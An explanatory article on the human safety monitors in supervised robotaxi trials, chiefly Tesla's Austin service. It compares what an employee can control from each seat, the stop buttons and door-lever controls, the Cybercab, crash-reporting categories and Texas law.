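# Safety monitors in supervised robotaxi trials: what a passenger-seat operator can and cannot control

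## What a safety monitor is, and how watching differs from intervening

A safety monitor is a company employee who rides in the front passenger seat of a self-driving car during a trial, watches the road and can order the car to stop. The monitor has no steering wheel or pedals within reach. Several companies that run self-driving taxis, or robotaxis, have used monitors as an intermediate step between having a person at the wheel and having no employee in the car. The main recent case is Tesla's service, which opened in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025.

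Sawyer Merritt, who promotes Tesla online, rode in the back of one of the robotaxis that day. He wrote in a post, which appears in Entrepreneur's *Tesla Robotaxis Are Now Driving Themselves in Austin*, that nobody sat in the driver's seat and that the monitor in the passenger seat had no steering or pedals. Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* describes other livestreams in which monitors gripped a handle on the right side of the seat and said little to riders who tried to chat. Engadget could not confirm that the handle held emergency controls, and Fortune (2025) found it unclear what influence, if any, the monitors had over the car.

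Merritt's post also described the ride as "FSD Unsupervised" (FSD is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software), although an employee sat watching next to the empty driver's seat. Whether the ride was supervised depends on what the word means. People use it for watching a car, being able to stop it and being able to drive it, which are very different powers.

### The driving task, and what happens when the system cannot go on

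The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. (Its international twin, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is current but under review.) SAE, an association of engineers, counts six parts in what it calls the dynamic driving task:

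- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- watching the surroundings, which includes recognising what is there and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres, such as a lane change
- making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals

The driving task does not include choosing the destination or the time of the trip. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, even if only in certain places or conditions.

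SAE's six levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5, describe how driving is divided between a human and the system. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while a human driver watches the road, responds to anything the system can't handle, and takes over immediately when necessary. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, but a qualified person must be ready to take over when it issues an alert. A Level 4 ADS also handles its own failures, provided that the car stays within set conditions, such as a district, a speed range or daylight. The people inside are passengers. A Level 5 ADS does the same without those conditions.

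The manufacturer assigns a system's level according to what it has designed the system to do, and no test determines the level. SAE International says a Level 4 design on a test vehicle remains Level 4 even if a test driver has to supervise it. A company can therefore correctly call its robotaxi Level 4 while the car still needs the employee in the front seat. The label describes what the system is meant to do and is not evidence that it can do it.

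"Fallback" is what happens when the automated driving system (ADS) cannot keep driving because a part has failed or the car is leaving the conditions it was designed for. At Level 3 the person takes over, while at Level 4 the ADS brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

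A car can reach a minimal risk condition by pulling onto the shoulder or by stopping in its current path, depending on the failure and the surroundings, so it may still block a lane. A proposal to United Nations vehicle regulators leaves similar latitude. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements specify when a car must reach a minimal risk condition but leave open how it gets there and where it ends up. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a legal commentary on this ambiguity.

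Fallback also doesn't cover errors that the system fails to detect, and these are a large part of the case for having a monitor. If the sensors and computer are working normally and the car is within its operating conditions, but the software fails to register a cyclist, nothing triggers the fallback. Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on the safety of automated vehicles, calls it a common misconception that a Level 3 driver is supposed to notice objects that a working system has missed. The Level 3 driver needs only to be receptive to an alert or an obvious breakdown, which SAE International compares to hearing a telephone ring without having been monitoring it. A safety monitor has to watch the road, because an undetected error sets off no alarm.

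### Watching, ordering a stop and driving

SAE International defines monitoring a driving system's performance as evaluating whether it is driving appropriately. Supervising includes monitoring but also requires responding as needed to perform the driving task, and SAE warns against using "monitor" to mean "supervise". By this definition, a person without a wheel or pedals cannot fully supervise a car, because they can see everything a driver would see but can respond in hardly any of the ways a driver would.

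The looser everyday definitions are simpler to use here. Supervision means watching the system and judging whether it drives acceptably, and an intervention is any act that changes what the car does. Giving a stop command and taking the wheel are both interventions, but taking the wheel gives the monitor much more control.

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi on a two-lane street pulls out at 30 mph to pass a parked van, but its software has not detected an oncoming car. At that speed, the robotaxi travels 44 feet every second.

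A person who can only watch may well see an oncoming car in time to avoid a collision, but cannot change what the robotaxi does. They can warn the riders to brace themselves and tell the engineers about it afterwards.

With a stop command, the same person can make the robotaxi brake. This helps a good deal, since any collision will be slower and the oncoming driver has more time to react. But the robotaxi then stops in the wrong lane, beside the van. Ordering it to pull over instead leaves the car's own system to choose the spot and the path to it, and that system missed the oncoming car in the first place.

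If a robotaxi is passing a van, a person at the wheel can brake and steer back in behind it, or finish the pass if there is room. Nobody else in the car can steer.

If the hazard had been a pedestrian straight ahead, the stop command would have come much closer to what a driver can do, because a driver would probably have braked too. The command is most useful when stopping is the right response and least useful when the car is already somewhere it should not be. In either case, it helps only if the monitor notices the hazard early enough to use it.

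SAE International's categories do not settle whether a safety monitor is a passenger or a driver. SAE allows that a passenger in a car without driver's controls might demand a stop by pulling an emergency lever, and the ADS would then either reach a minimal risk condition or stop in its path. Being able to order a stop therefore does not make a passenger a driver. Yet one of SAE's examples of a "remote driver" is a person in the back seat who holds down a button on the key fob while a Level 2 feature parks the car, and lets go if a dog runs in front of it. That person counts as a driver because the design relies on him or her to look out for the dog. A safety monitor has about as much equipment as the passenger with the lever, but a duty to watch much like that of the person with the key fob. Legal definitions of a driver may differ from SAE's.

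### Where a safety operator can be

"Safety operator" is a useful general term for the employee, whichever seat they occupy. An operator in the driver's seat, called a safety driver, can watch the road, steer the car and stop it. An operator in the front passenger seat has nearly the same view of the road but no steering wheel or pedals. The view ahead is worse from the rear seat.

The operator can also be outside the car. Tesla used following cars in some cases at the Austin launch, with remote drivers as a further backup, according to The American Bazaar. People in a following car can see how the robotaxi behaves, but they cannot change what it does without some link to it.

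Control room staff can either assist a car or drive it. In remote assistance, a person sends advice or a permission and the car continues to drive itself. In an example from SAE International, a car has stopped for a large object, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to drive over it. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance. Much less is known about using remote staff as the safety backup in a road test. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* does not offer even preliminary guidance on it, because too little had been published.

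Companies tend to start with an operator in the driver's seat, then move that person to the front passenger seat, and finally take them out of the car, with control-room staff backing up the later stages. AARP reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, planned its San Francisco service in this order. Moving the operator to the passenger seat takes away nearly all of their power to intervene but leaves their ability to supervise almost unchanged.

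Companies usually follow this order, but not always. Tesla's monitors in Austin sat in the passenger seat while its employees in the San Francisco Bay Area sat behind the wheel, according to Briefly's *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor*. Tesla calls both groups safety monitors, but the Bay Area employees were safety drivers in the sense used here.

### The passenger seat from 2018 to 2025

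Yandex, a Russian technology company, used this arrangement before Tesla did. It had been testing robotaxis in public in Russia since August 2018, and in January 2019 it brought a converted Toyota Prius to CES, the electronics fair in Las Vegas. Yandex said the car was running with only a safety engineer in the front passenger seat, on streets with speeds of up to 45 mph, and that its services in two Russian cities had already given more than 2,000 rides in the same way. After the fair, Yandex (2019) reported carrying dozens of passengers in Las Vegas.

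These are the company's own figures, but some outside reporting supports its account of the seating. A VentureBeat reporter rode in the back with the head of the project while an engineer sat in the front passenger seat and the driver's seat stayed empty. Automotive News Europe, however, described a safety driver behind the wheel on its own ride that month. Yandex may not have run every demonstration the same way, or one of the reports may be mistaken. When the company returned to Las Vegas a year later, BBC's *CES 2020* again described a car with no driver at the wheel.

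Cruise followed in San Francisco in December 2020. Its California permit covered only five cars, and the company's video of the first trip showed a residential neighbourhood at night where the only other cars were parked, according to Axios' *Cruise unleashes driverless test cars in San Francisco* (2020). A Cruise spokesperson told Axios that the passenger-seat operator held a "kill switch" and had no access to the usual driver controls. This described the job more clearly than the public accounts of the first day in Austin did.

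Nevada had by then approved driverless tests by Motional, a joint venture of the carmaker Hyundai and the parts supplier Aptiv. The state did not require anyone behind the wheel, but Motional chose to keep a person in the passenger seat. Crowe (2020), in *Motional fully driverless vehicle tests approved in Nevada*, calls this person a "safety driver", while Motional used the title "safety steward", so job titles are an unreliable guide to the role. Motional (2021) announced that the tests took place in Las Vegas in February 2021. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, stewards watched the route and could stop the vehicle, but none had needed to. That record is hard to interpret without the number of miles driven, because it could reflect either a very good system or a short test on easy roads.

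Beijing's authorities decided where the operator sat, and the sequence of seats is better documented there than in any other trial described here. Operators had previously sat behind the wheel, ready to take over (Global Times). In April 2022 the city permitted Baidu and Pony.ai to carry the public with nobody in the driver's seat, provided that a safety supervisor sat in the front passenger seat (Associated Press, *China grants first driverless taxi permits to Baidu, Pony.ai*, 2022). The permits covered 14 cars in 60 square kilometres of Yizhuang, a southern suburb (Fan, 2022). In November new permits let the supervisor move to the back seats, with up to ten cars for each company (China Daily).

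The arrangement was more than six years old when Tesla adopted it. Beijing's public ride-hailing in 2022 appears to contradict The American Bazaar's claim that Tesla was unique in putting safety monitors into a commercial service. ArenaEV's *Tesla Robotaxi arrives with a chaperone in the front seat* reported that Tesla's launch rules, which Merritt relayed two days before the opening, placed an employee in the front passenger seat on every trip. The cars covered 499 miles in 112 rides on the first day, according to a screen in a photograph that the programme's head posted. Tesla began carrying members of the public in Austin without an employee in the car on 22 January 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Is Now Publicly Driving With Nobody Inside* (2026), but at first only a few cars ran this way and the rest of the fleet kept its monitors.

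## Choosing the seat and the controls

Tesla's Austin service opened with Model Y cars, which have a full set of driving controls. The wheel and pedals are in front of the left-hand seat, which stayed empty. The monitor sat in the right-hand front seat, between the centre touchscreen and the door. Tesla's launch rules barred riders from sitting in the left-hand front seat and from handling the wheel or pedals, according to Karan Singh's launch coverage, which appears below Cristovao's *How to Restart Your Tesla, Reboot or Reset Your Frozen Screen*.

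A monitor in the passenger seat could reach across and touch the wheel, but that might not help. Notebookcheck reports that in the cars that began running without a monitor in early 2026, nudging the wheel does not give a rider control, and too many nudges make the car pull over. Tesla may have set up the monitored cars differently. If it did not, grabbing the wheel in an emergency would only have given the monitor another way to request a pull-over.

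### What the monitor could operate

The best-documented control is a touchscreen button marked "Stop in Lane", which tells the car to stop where it is rather than pull over. In Singh's account of the launch, riders had two safety buttons on the rear screen, "Pull Over" and "Support", and the monitor had one additional control, "Stop in Lane", on the main screen.

Ride video confirms that a monitor used the button. Two days after the opening, Tesla investor Dave Lee was filming his robotaxi ride when a UPS truck backed into the space the car was steering towards. The monitor pressed Stop in Lane on the centre touchscreen, according to Teslarati's *Watch the first true Tesla Robotaxi intervention by safety monitor*. Futurism and EVwire also describe the press, but they appear to rely on the same video, so they aren't independent confirmation.

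The evidence that the monitor could also order a pull-over is less direct. Singh calls Stop in Lane an additional control, which suggests that the monitor also had the riders' buttons. Employees in the front passenger seats of test cars had buttons to stop the car or have it pull over, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases details about 'Robotaxi' launch*. Notebookcheck's *Tesla robotaxi interface leaks on Model Y as Texas demands launch delay* describes a photo of a developer's screen in a test car with two large buttons, "Pull Over" and "Emergency Stop". Tesla may have renamed the emergency stop "Stop in Lane" for the launch, but that is a guess.

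Tesla promises riders on its web page *Robotaxi* that they can always request a pull-over or a stop. The car chooses where to stop, and sometimes chooses badly. EVwire lists one ride on which the rider pressed Pull Over and the car, waiting behind traffic, stopped partly inside an intersection.

Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), written for police and fire crews, describes a Support icon on both the front and rear touchscreens that opens a voice link to Tesla's staff when touched. The plan does not mention monitors, and this version dates from April 2026, so it doesn't establish what the front screen offered on the first day. A conversation is too slow to prevent a collision, so the call is mainly useful once the car has stopped.

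The plan describes two other ways to make the car park. Tesla designed the Model Y to leave its autonomous mode and park if a cabin door opens and stays open, or if a passenger's seat belt comes unbuckled. Anyone in the car can open a door or unbuckle a belt, but Tesla recommends these actions to emergency crews as ways to prevent further movement, not to monitors as controls. Tesla does not explain what the car would do if a door opened at 40 mph.

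### The dispute over the door button

A monitor has to glance away from the road to find a button on a touchscreen. A physical switch under the thumb would be quicker, and many viewers of the launch videos thought they had seen one because monitors were holding their fingers over a button on the passenger's door. In an ordinary Model Y, that button opens the door electrically.

Aregay's *Elon Musk Responds to The Suggestion* describes the argument that followed. Critics thought the button was a "kill switch" and accused Tesla of moving the driver's controls across the car. An owner who posts as Bearded Tesla responded with a joke video in which he presses the button in his own Model Y, then cuts to an explosion. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied to the video twice with laughing emojis but did not explain why the monitors kept their hands at the button.

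Unlike the maker of the joke video, other owners tested the button. They pressed it while their cars were driving on Full Self-Driving, and the cars carried on as before. Aregay infers that Tesla had repurposed an otherwise unused button as a sort of emergency brake in the robotaxis.

That inference goes well beyond the test. The owners showed that the software in a customer's car does not respond to the door button while the car is moving. They did not press the button in a robotaxi, and the robotaxis had at least some software of their own, including the Stop in Lane button. The door button may have stopped the robotaxi, or it may have marked a moment in the recording for engineers to look at later. The test also does not rule out the view of some Tesla fans that the monitors were just resting a hand on the door handle.

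The monitors' habit of hovering over the door button for hours is some evidence that it works, since people seldom do that with a switch that does nothing. Lee's video is weak evidence against this, because the monitor in it used the touchscreen when the car needed to be stopped, which would be a strange choice with a faster control already under the hand. Perhaps the door button braked harder and Tesla wanted monitors to save it for worse situations.

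Later evidence comes from the Cybercab, the two-seat robotaxi that Tesla launched in September 2026. Pulling its door lever all the way up makes the car stop in its lane, according to Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026). Tesla has therefore connected a door control to a stop command at least once, which makes the theory about the Model Y more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Some later coverage left out this uncertainty. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*, for instance, describes the monitor pressing a "kill switch" as fact, without identifying the button or adding evidence. A video of a car braking after its monitor pressed the door button, or a plain statement from Tesla, would largely settle the question.

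### What each seat can do

Any comparison of seats needs to list remote staff separately, because Tesla lets them drive. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey, quoted in Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*, Tesla says a remote operator takes direct control only as the last step, after other measures have failed. According to Attack of the Fanboy, the operator can take over only when the car is moving at about 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. These limits prevent a remote operator from rescuing a car in moving traffic.

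The table covers the Model Y service. "Not documented" means that the sources named here do not establish the function for that seat.

| Function | Driver's seat | Front passenger seat | Rear seat | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | Yes, with the wheel | No | No | Only from about 2 mph or less, then up to 10 mph |
| Brake | Yes, with the pedal | No pedal, only stop commands | No pedal, only a pull-over request | Same limits as steering |
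| Accelerate | Yes, with the pedal | No | No | Same limits as steering |
| Stop in lane | Yes, by braking | Yes, on the centre screen | Not documented as a button | Can disable autonomous mode; effect on a moving car not documented |
| Pull over | Yes, by driving to the side | Very probably, on the screen | Yes, on the rear screen | Not documented |
| Change route | Yes, by driving another way | Not documented | Not documented for the Model Y; Cybercab riders can change the destination in the app | Yes, by closing off an area or sending the car to a charging station or car park |
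| Call support | Yes, on the front screen | Yes, on the front screen | Yes, on the rear screen | They are the support |
| Move a stuck car | Yes | No, unless the monitor changes seats | No | Yes, at low speed |

The two middle columns are much alike. While the car is moving, the only documented control that a monitor has and a rider lacks is Stop in Lane. Otherwise, they differ mainly in the monitor's duty to watch the road. After a stop, the monitor can also move to the driver's seat, which Tesla forbids riders to do.

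The row for changing the route covers a common problem. Suppose the monitor sees a flooded underpass two blocks ahead. A driver would turn onto another street, but the monitor has no documented way to make the car do that, and can only stop it or call someone who can redirect it. Tesla's staff can redirect a whole fleet. When police report a closure, the staff keep cars out of the area within 1,000 feet of it for about an hour, according to Tesla.

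### Other ways to equip a passenger seat

Like Cruise and Motional, Tesla put an operator in the passenger seat who could order a stop. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the car then stops in its lane or pulls over, an important difference on a busy street.

Motional still uses employees in or near its cars. Motional (2026) tells emergency crews in Nevada that their first contact will be staff in the front seat or in a car following directly behind. The following car is used only for driverless operation. Staff in it can reach the robotaxi within moments once it stops, but following closely does not let them brake it.

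A driving instructor has more control from the same seat than a safety monitor. Driving-school cars often have a second brake pedal in the front passenger's footwell, linked to the learner's pedal. The instructor can press it lightly to slow the car by 10 mph, then let go and continue the lesson. The pedal acts on the brakes directly, whereas Stop in Lane sends a request to the car's computer, has only one setting, and brings the car to a stop.

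A second brake pedal, like a stop command, would have been little help when a robotaxi needed to be steered out of trouble. A driving instructor can reach over and turn the wheel, but that works because the learner's car is not driving itself.

None of the accounts named here explains why Tesla did not fit a pedal. Jalopnik repeats Electrek's opinion that Tesla left the driver's seat empty because it looks better that way. That opinion is about the seat, and appearance would be a weak reason to omit a pedal, which would sit in the footwell, where few riders would film it.

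Any company fitting a second brake pedal to a robotaxi would have to make the automated driving system keep steering while a person brakes, and would have to test that combination. In an ordinary car with driver assistance, braking commonly switches the system off and leaves the driver to steer. In a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, that would leave nobody steering. This problem may or may not have influenced Tesla.

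On some slow automated shuttles, the kind that run loops around a campus or a business park, the attendant steers, accelerates and brakes with a hand-held controller much like one for a games console. These shuttles may have no driver's seat, and the attendant does not need a particular seat to use the controller. This is far more control than a robotaxi monitor has. But the controller suits a vehicle moving at little more than walking pace, usually one that has already stopped and needs to get around something, and would be poorly suited to swerving at 40 mph.

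Tesla has used something similar off the road. Zlatev (2025) reports in *Tesla takes car without steering wheel on public roads* that employees used a sort of gaming controller to position a Cybercab inside exhibition halls, but that nobody could do this during a robotaxi ride.

### Back to the driver's seat for the motorway

On 1 September 2025 Tesla extended the Austin service to motorways and moved the operator to the driver's seat for those trips, making that person a safety driver. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* reported the change. The move needed no new equipment because the cars already had a steering wheel and pedals.

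Having someone in the driver's seat on motorway trips seemed to conflict with version 1.2 of Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, from 21 August 2025. It told the emergency services that nobody would be in the driver's seat while the car was in autonomous mode. Either that statement was out of date within eleven days, or Tesla did not count the motorway trips as autonomous mode. The April 2026 version contains the same sentence.

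Electrek offers two explanations, neither of which comes from Tesla. One is the added risk of driving at motorway speeds. The other is a Texas law, Senate Bill 2807, which took effect on the same day. By Electrek's account, the law required companies running driverless cars to show that their systems met SAE Level 4 or 5 and could reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. Electrek reasons that Level 4 allows no human oversight, so a person behind the wheel would return the service to Level 2 and spare Tesla from having to prove that it met those requirements.

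One step in the legal explanation is weak, because under SAE's definitions a Level 4 test car does not drop to Level 2 when someone supervises it from the driver's seat. Texas could have written a different rule into its law, but Electrek quotes no such passage. A legal requirement of this kind would also have applied equally to city streets and motorways, yet according to TechSpot, most of the roughly 50 robotaxis in Austin still had an operator in the front passenger seat in spring 2026. Tesla might have satisfied the state by then, so this does not rule out the legal explanation, but speed is a simpler one.

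If speed was the reason, Tesla had judged that a stop command was enough backup on city streets but not on a motorway. A car that stops in its lane on a city street is a nuisance and sometimes a danger, but on a motorway it blocks traffic doing 70 mph. Pulling over instead may require the car to cross several lanes. Tesla notes in its plan for emergency crews that a robotaxi on a highway may need some time to find a safe place to stop after reaching the rightmost lane.

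The seat change shows that Tesla could have had a safety driver in these cars from the first day without changing the hardware, but chose not to on city streets. It does not show that the passenger seat was good enough in town, because some urban hazards need steering too. Electrek, a persistent critic of the service, called the passenger seat "undoubtedly less safe" than the driver's seat but thought it added little risk at low speeds. That seems a fair estimate of the added risk, though it is still a guess.

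### The Cybercab

The Cybercab removes that choice because it has no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, and both of its seats are open to riders. Tesla put it into service in Austin in early September 2026 (Condon, 2026, *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’*). A day later, federal regulators opened an investigation into how Tesla had certified the car as meeting safety standards (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*).

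A physical button marked "STOP" is on the ceiling between the two dome lights. Pressing it sends a request to pull over immediately, ends the ride and connects the cabin to Tesla's support staff. The car then pulls over to the side of the road as soon as it safely can, rather than stopping on the spot, and this may take longer on a highway. Riders can make the same request with Pull Over on the touchscreen or in the app, and Tesla asks them to keep the ceiling button for emergencies.

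A Cybercab rider who wants to stop the car in its lane has to use the door. A light pull on the door lever during a ride does not stop the car. A full pull triggers the mechanical release, which opens the door, ends the trip and stops the car in its lane as soon as safely possible, though at high speed the car might pull over instead. Tesla reserves this for immediate danger and warns that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident. A monitor in the Model Y could stop the car in its lane from a touchscreen, without opening a door. Tesla's guide for Cybercab riders includes no equivalent button, and it is not publicly known whether employees have one.

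The Cybercab also has a very limited manual driving control, a joystick on the central touchscreen. In September 2026 two riders, Matthew Skrzypczak and David Moss, posted videos of the joystick, which came with buttons to stop the car and sound the horn. Neither could move the car with it, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026). TechSpot (2026) noticed that some of the camera pictures beside the joystick seemed to come from an earlier location, which would be alarming if the joystick had been working for the riders.

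Tesla intends the touchscreen joystick for employees and emergency crews. In its manual for those crews, quoted in Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs*, the company confirms that people can sometimes move an operable Cybercab with onboard controls. EVwire thinks an employee was using the touchscreen to reposition a car at a charging station in Austin, but admits that this is partly speculation. Electrek (2026) considers the joystick fine for crossing a car park at walking speed, but not a serious answer to a regulator's questions about a car without a steering wheel. Even with permission to use the joystick, a monitor could not rely on it in traffic.

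A person can drive some of Tesla's test Cybercabs using accelerator and brake pedals and a left-side wheel that steers by electronic signal, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026). Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, has also said that the car can have a wheel and pedals if necessary. A safety driver could therefore supervise the software in one of these cars before Tesla runs that software in the standard version.

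In a standard Cybercab, a monitor would take up one of the two seats, leaving room for one rider. The monitor could watch the road, ask for a pull-over, force a stop with the door lever and call support. If the car then got stuck in a junction, the monitor could not drive it away, because neither seat has driving controls. Without low-voltage power, the touchscreen would fail too. The Autopian's *The First Responder’s Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* points out that anyone in such a bare cabin can do little once the power is gone. The monitor could still get out using the door lever, but someone would have to move the car.

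## Who is in charge: how companies and regulators describe the monitor's authority

A monitor may be able to stop the car with a button, but that does not establish what the monitor is responsible for. Tesla could expect the monitor to watch every second of the trip and answer for missed hazards, or to reassure riders and call for help. Tesla's public documents leave the role largely undefined, and most regulators have not defined it either. They wrote their rules for a person at the wheel or for a car with no human driver, and a monitor fits neither description well.

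### What Tesla has told riders and officials

Before the launch, Musk had promised rides with "no one in the car", according to The Express Tribune's *Tesla's 'Robotaxi' won't be driverless, set to launch with 'human monitors'* (2025). In its June 2025 invitations, Tesla instead told riders that a Tesla Safety Monitor would accompany them in the front right passenger seat. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla invites Robotaxi Early Access riders for 22nd June launch in Austin* reproduced the email, and Reuters' *Tesla invites select few to Texas robotaxi trial* (2025) described the same arrangement from social media posts and screenshots. Tesla Oracle also quotes Musk saying Tesla was being "super paranoid about safety", but he said this in an update about the launch schedule, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted the monitor to do.

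Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* do not mention a monitor. They call for riders to behave reasonably towards the car and "any Robotaxi support staff", which could mean the person in the front seat, someone on the support line, or both.

Tesla is much plainer about its other ride service, in which a safety driver sits at the wheel. Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service* class those cars as Level 2, state that this does not make them autonomous, and require "active driver supervision and readiness to assume the driving task". In the accompanying rules, Tesla asks riders not to distract the driver. The Austin rules contain no such request, although a monitor there also has to concentrate on the road. Tesla may have written the Austin rules with the later service in mind, which would have no monitor in the car.

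Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* comes closest to a published requirement that monitors pay attention. It says that when a "Robotaxi safety driver" is in the car, the software uses the cabin camera to detect whether that person is inattentive. This suggests that Tesla expects the person to pay attention. But the term could include passenger-seat monitors, or only the employees who sat behind the wheel on motorway trips. Tesla also calls its Bay Area drivers safety monitors, so its job titles don't settle which meaning is intended.

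TechSpot reports that Tesla said its Austin cars remained under "active human supervision" at this stage of testing. If that is Tesla's own wording, it is close to what Tesla requires of its Level 2 drivers, except that a monitor cannot take over driving.

Tesla has given officials more detail about its remote operators and California drivers than about its monitors. In a February 2026 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses ride services in the state, Tesla (2026) described Austin as an "autonomous rideshare service" that had run since June 2025. The remote operators who support it, some of them in the Bay Area, hold US driving licences, work inside the country and undergo background checks and drug and alcohol tests. Tesla's California drivers take classroom and behind-the-wheel training and are routinely audited afterwards. The filing does not mention the employees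 in Austin's front passenger seats, although most of the cars there still carried one. Tesla did not have to describe them because the proceeding concerned California, but it did volunteer a footnote about Austin's remote staff.

Tesla's plan for emergency crews gives authority over the automated driving system to "a Tesla representative", who can disable autonomous mode. The car then cannot resume autonomous driving until a representative has reviewed the incident and explicitly restarted it. In the plan, the representative is usually someone at the other end of the voice link. It is unclear whether a monitor in the car also counts as one.

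These descriptions give a monitor a title, a seat and probably a duty to pay attention, but the instructions that would show how much authority the monitor has are not public. It matters, for example, whether a monitor may stop the car when merely uneasy or must wait until a collision looks likely. A company that wants smooth rides on video would answer that differently from one that wants to catch every error.

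### How Cruise, Waymo and Zoox describe their operators

In 2020, Cruise said its passenger-seat operator had a kill switch but no driver's controls. This description was clearer than others, but Cruise did not explain when the operator should use the switch.

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, mostly avoids questions about a monitor's authority by normally putting its test employees, whom it calls autonomous specialists, behind the wheel, where they have the same authority as any driver. In Austin, it tested for six months with a safety driver and another six without one before opening to the public, according to Electrek. But when it began running minivans near Phoenix with an empty driver's seat in 2017, an employee at first rode in the back.

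Mathews (2025), in *Questions swirl as Tesla nears Austin launch day*, lists employees in the passenger or back seat among the limits companies set during a rollout, along with small service areas and rides only for friends and family. This description presents the passenger-seat employee as a temporary restriction on the service and gives little indication of who is in charge of the car.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, separates its test fleet of converted Toyota SUVs, which have an operator at the wheel, from its purpose-built robotaxi, which has no steering wheel. The Texas state police (DPS) page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists plans for emergency crews, with separate entries for "Zoox Robotaxi" and "Zoox Test Fleet". Tesla has a single entry, "Tesla Robotaxi", for a fleet that at the time included cars with and without a monitor.

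In the California proceeding, Waymo argued that companies running Level 2 cars should not be allowed to market them as "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi", and should have to obtain each rider's consent before a trip. Tesla replied that existing law already forbids misleading advertising and that the decision to engage a Level 2 system belongs to the driver. Waymo has an obvious interest in keeping a competitor from using the word "robotaxi", but riders would still want to know which kind of car had arrived before deciding whether to get in.

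### What a federal crash report records

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. The report includes a field called "Driver / Operator Type", which the *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines as the person responsible for driving the car, serving as its fallback or performing "any part of the dynamic driving task" when the crash happened.

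The company picks a category from a short list. "Consumer" is for private owners. "In-Vehicle (Commercial / Test)" means "an individual, other than a consumer, located within the subject vehicle". "Remote" covers someone outside the car who can drive it, act as its fallback or assist it. Another option combines the in-vehicle and remote categories. "None" means nobody was responsible for any part of the driving task.

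Whether a monitor belongs under "In-Vehicle" or "None" depends on whether Tesla relies on the monitor to notice what the system misses. SAE International, whose vocabulary the agency borrows, counts watching the surroundings as part of the driving task, so a monitor Tesla relies on in this way shares that task and belongs under "In-Vehicle". If the monitor is only a passenger with an extra button, "None" would be defensible, or "Remote" if control-room staff stood ready to help. The plain wording favours "In-Vehicle", since a company that pays someone to watch the road has given that person some responsibility.

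The "In-Vehicle" category covers both an employee with a brake pedal and one with a touchscreen. NHTSA's earlier *Incident Report Form* used the same categories. Readers of the public data can learn which seat the employee was in only from the written narrative, which companies may ask the agency to redact.

A separate field records whether the engaged system was an ADS or driver assistance. The company enters the highest level of automation that was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. If a safety driver grabs the wheel and switches off the ADS ten seconds before impact, the report still lists an ADS crash. This stops companies from handing control to a human at the last moment and blaming the human.

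When Tesla files an Austin crash under ADS, it tells the government that the system, not the employee, was driving. It also accepts stricter reporting requirements. Since June 2025 the order has required monthly reports of minor ADS crashes with property damage above $1,000, while for Level 2 systems it covers only more serious crashes, such as those with a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment. According to TechSpot, one of the Austin cars hit a fixed object in a car park, and Tesla reported the property damage. A similar crash in a Bay Area car with Level 2 software might never be made public, so comparing the two services by their crash counts would be misleading.

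An ADS entry is the company's own statement, so it does not mean that regulators agree that the car drives itself. NHTSA also warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains, in connection with the Cybercab, that manufacturers in the United States likewise certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards. Earlier, in May 2025, NHTSA demanded that Tesla state which level of automation it would deploy in Austin and whether the system had reached "acceptably safe behavioral competency", according to Mathews. Austin's transport department did not know the level either.

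### Texas, and whether the law requires a monitor

A 2017 Texas law, Senate Bill 2205, treats the owner of an engaged ADS as the operator for assessing compliance with traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car. The law does not require a licensed human operator while the system is engaged. Tesla owns and operates all of its robotaxis, so if one runs a red light in Austin with the system engaged, the violation is Tesla's, even with a monitor in the car.

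The law also denies cities authority over the trials. A month before the launch, Austin's transport department told Mathews that Texas law gave the city no power to make Tesla hand over its guide for emergency crews. Andre Jordan, a division chief at the fire department, said Tesla had made four changes to its plans that reassured him, but he would not say what they were. The front-seat employee may have been one of them, in which case the arrangement came from discussions rather than a rule.

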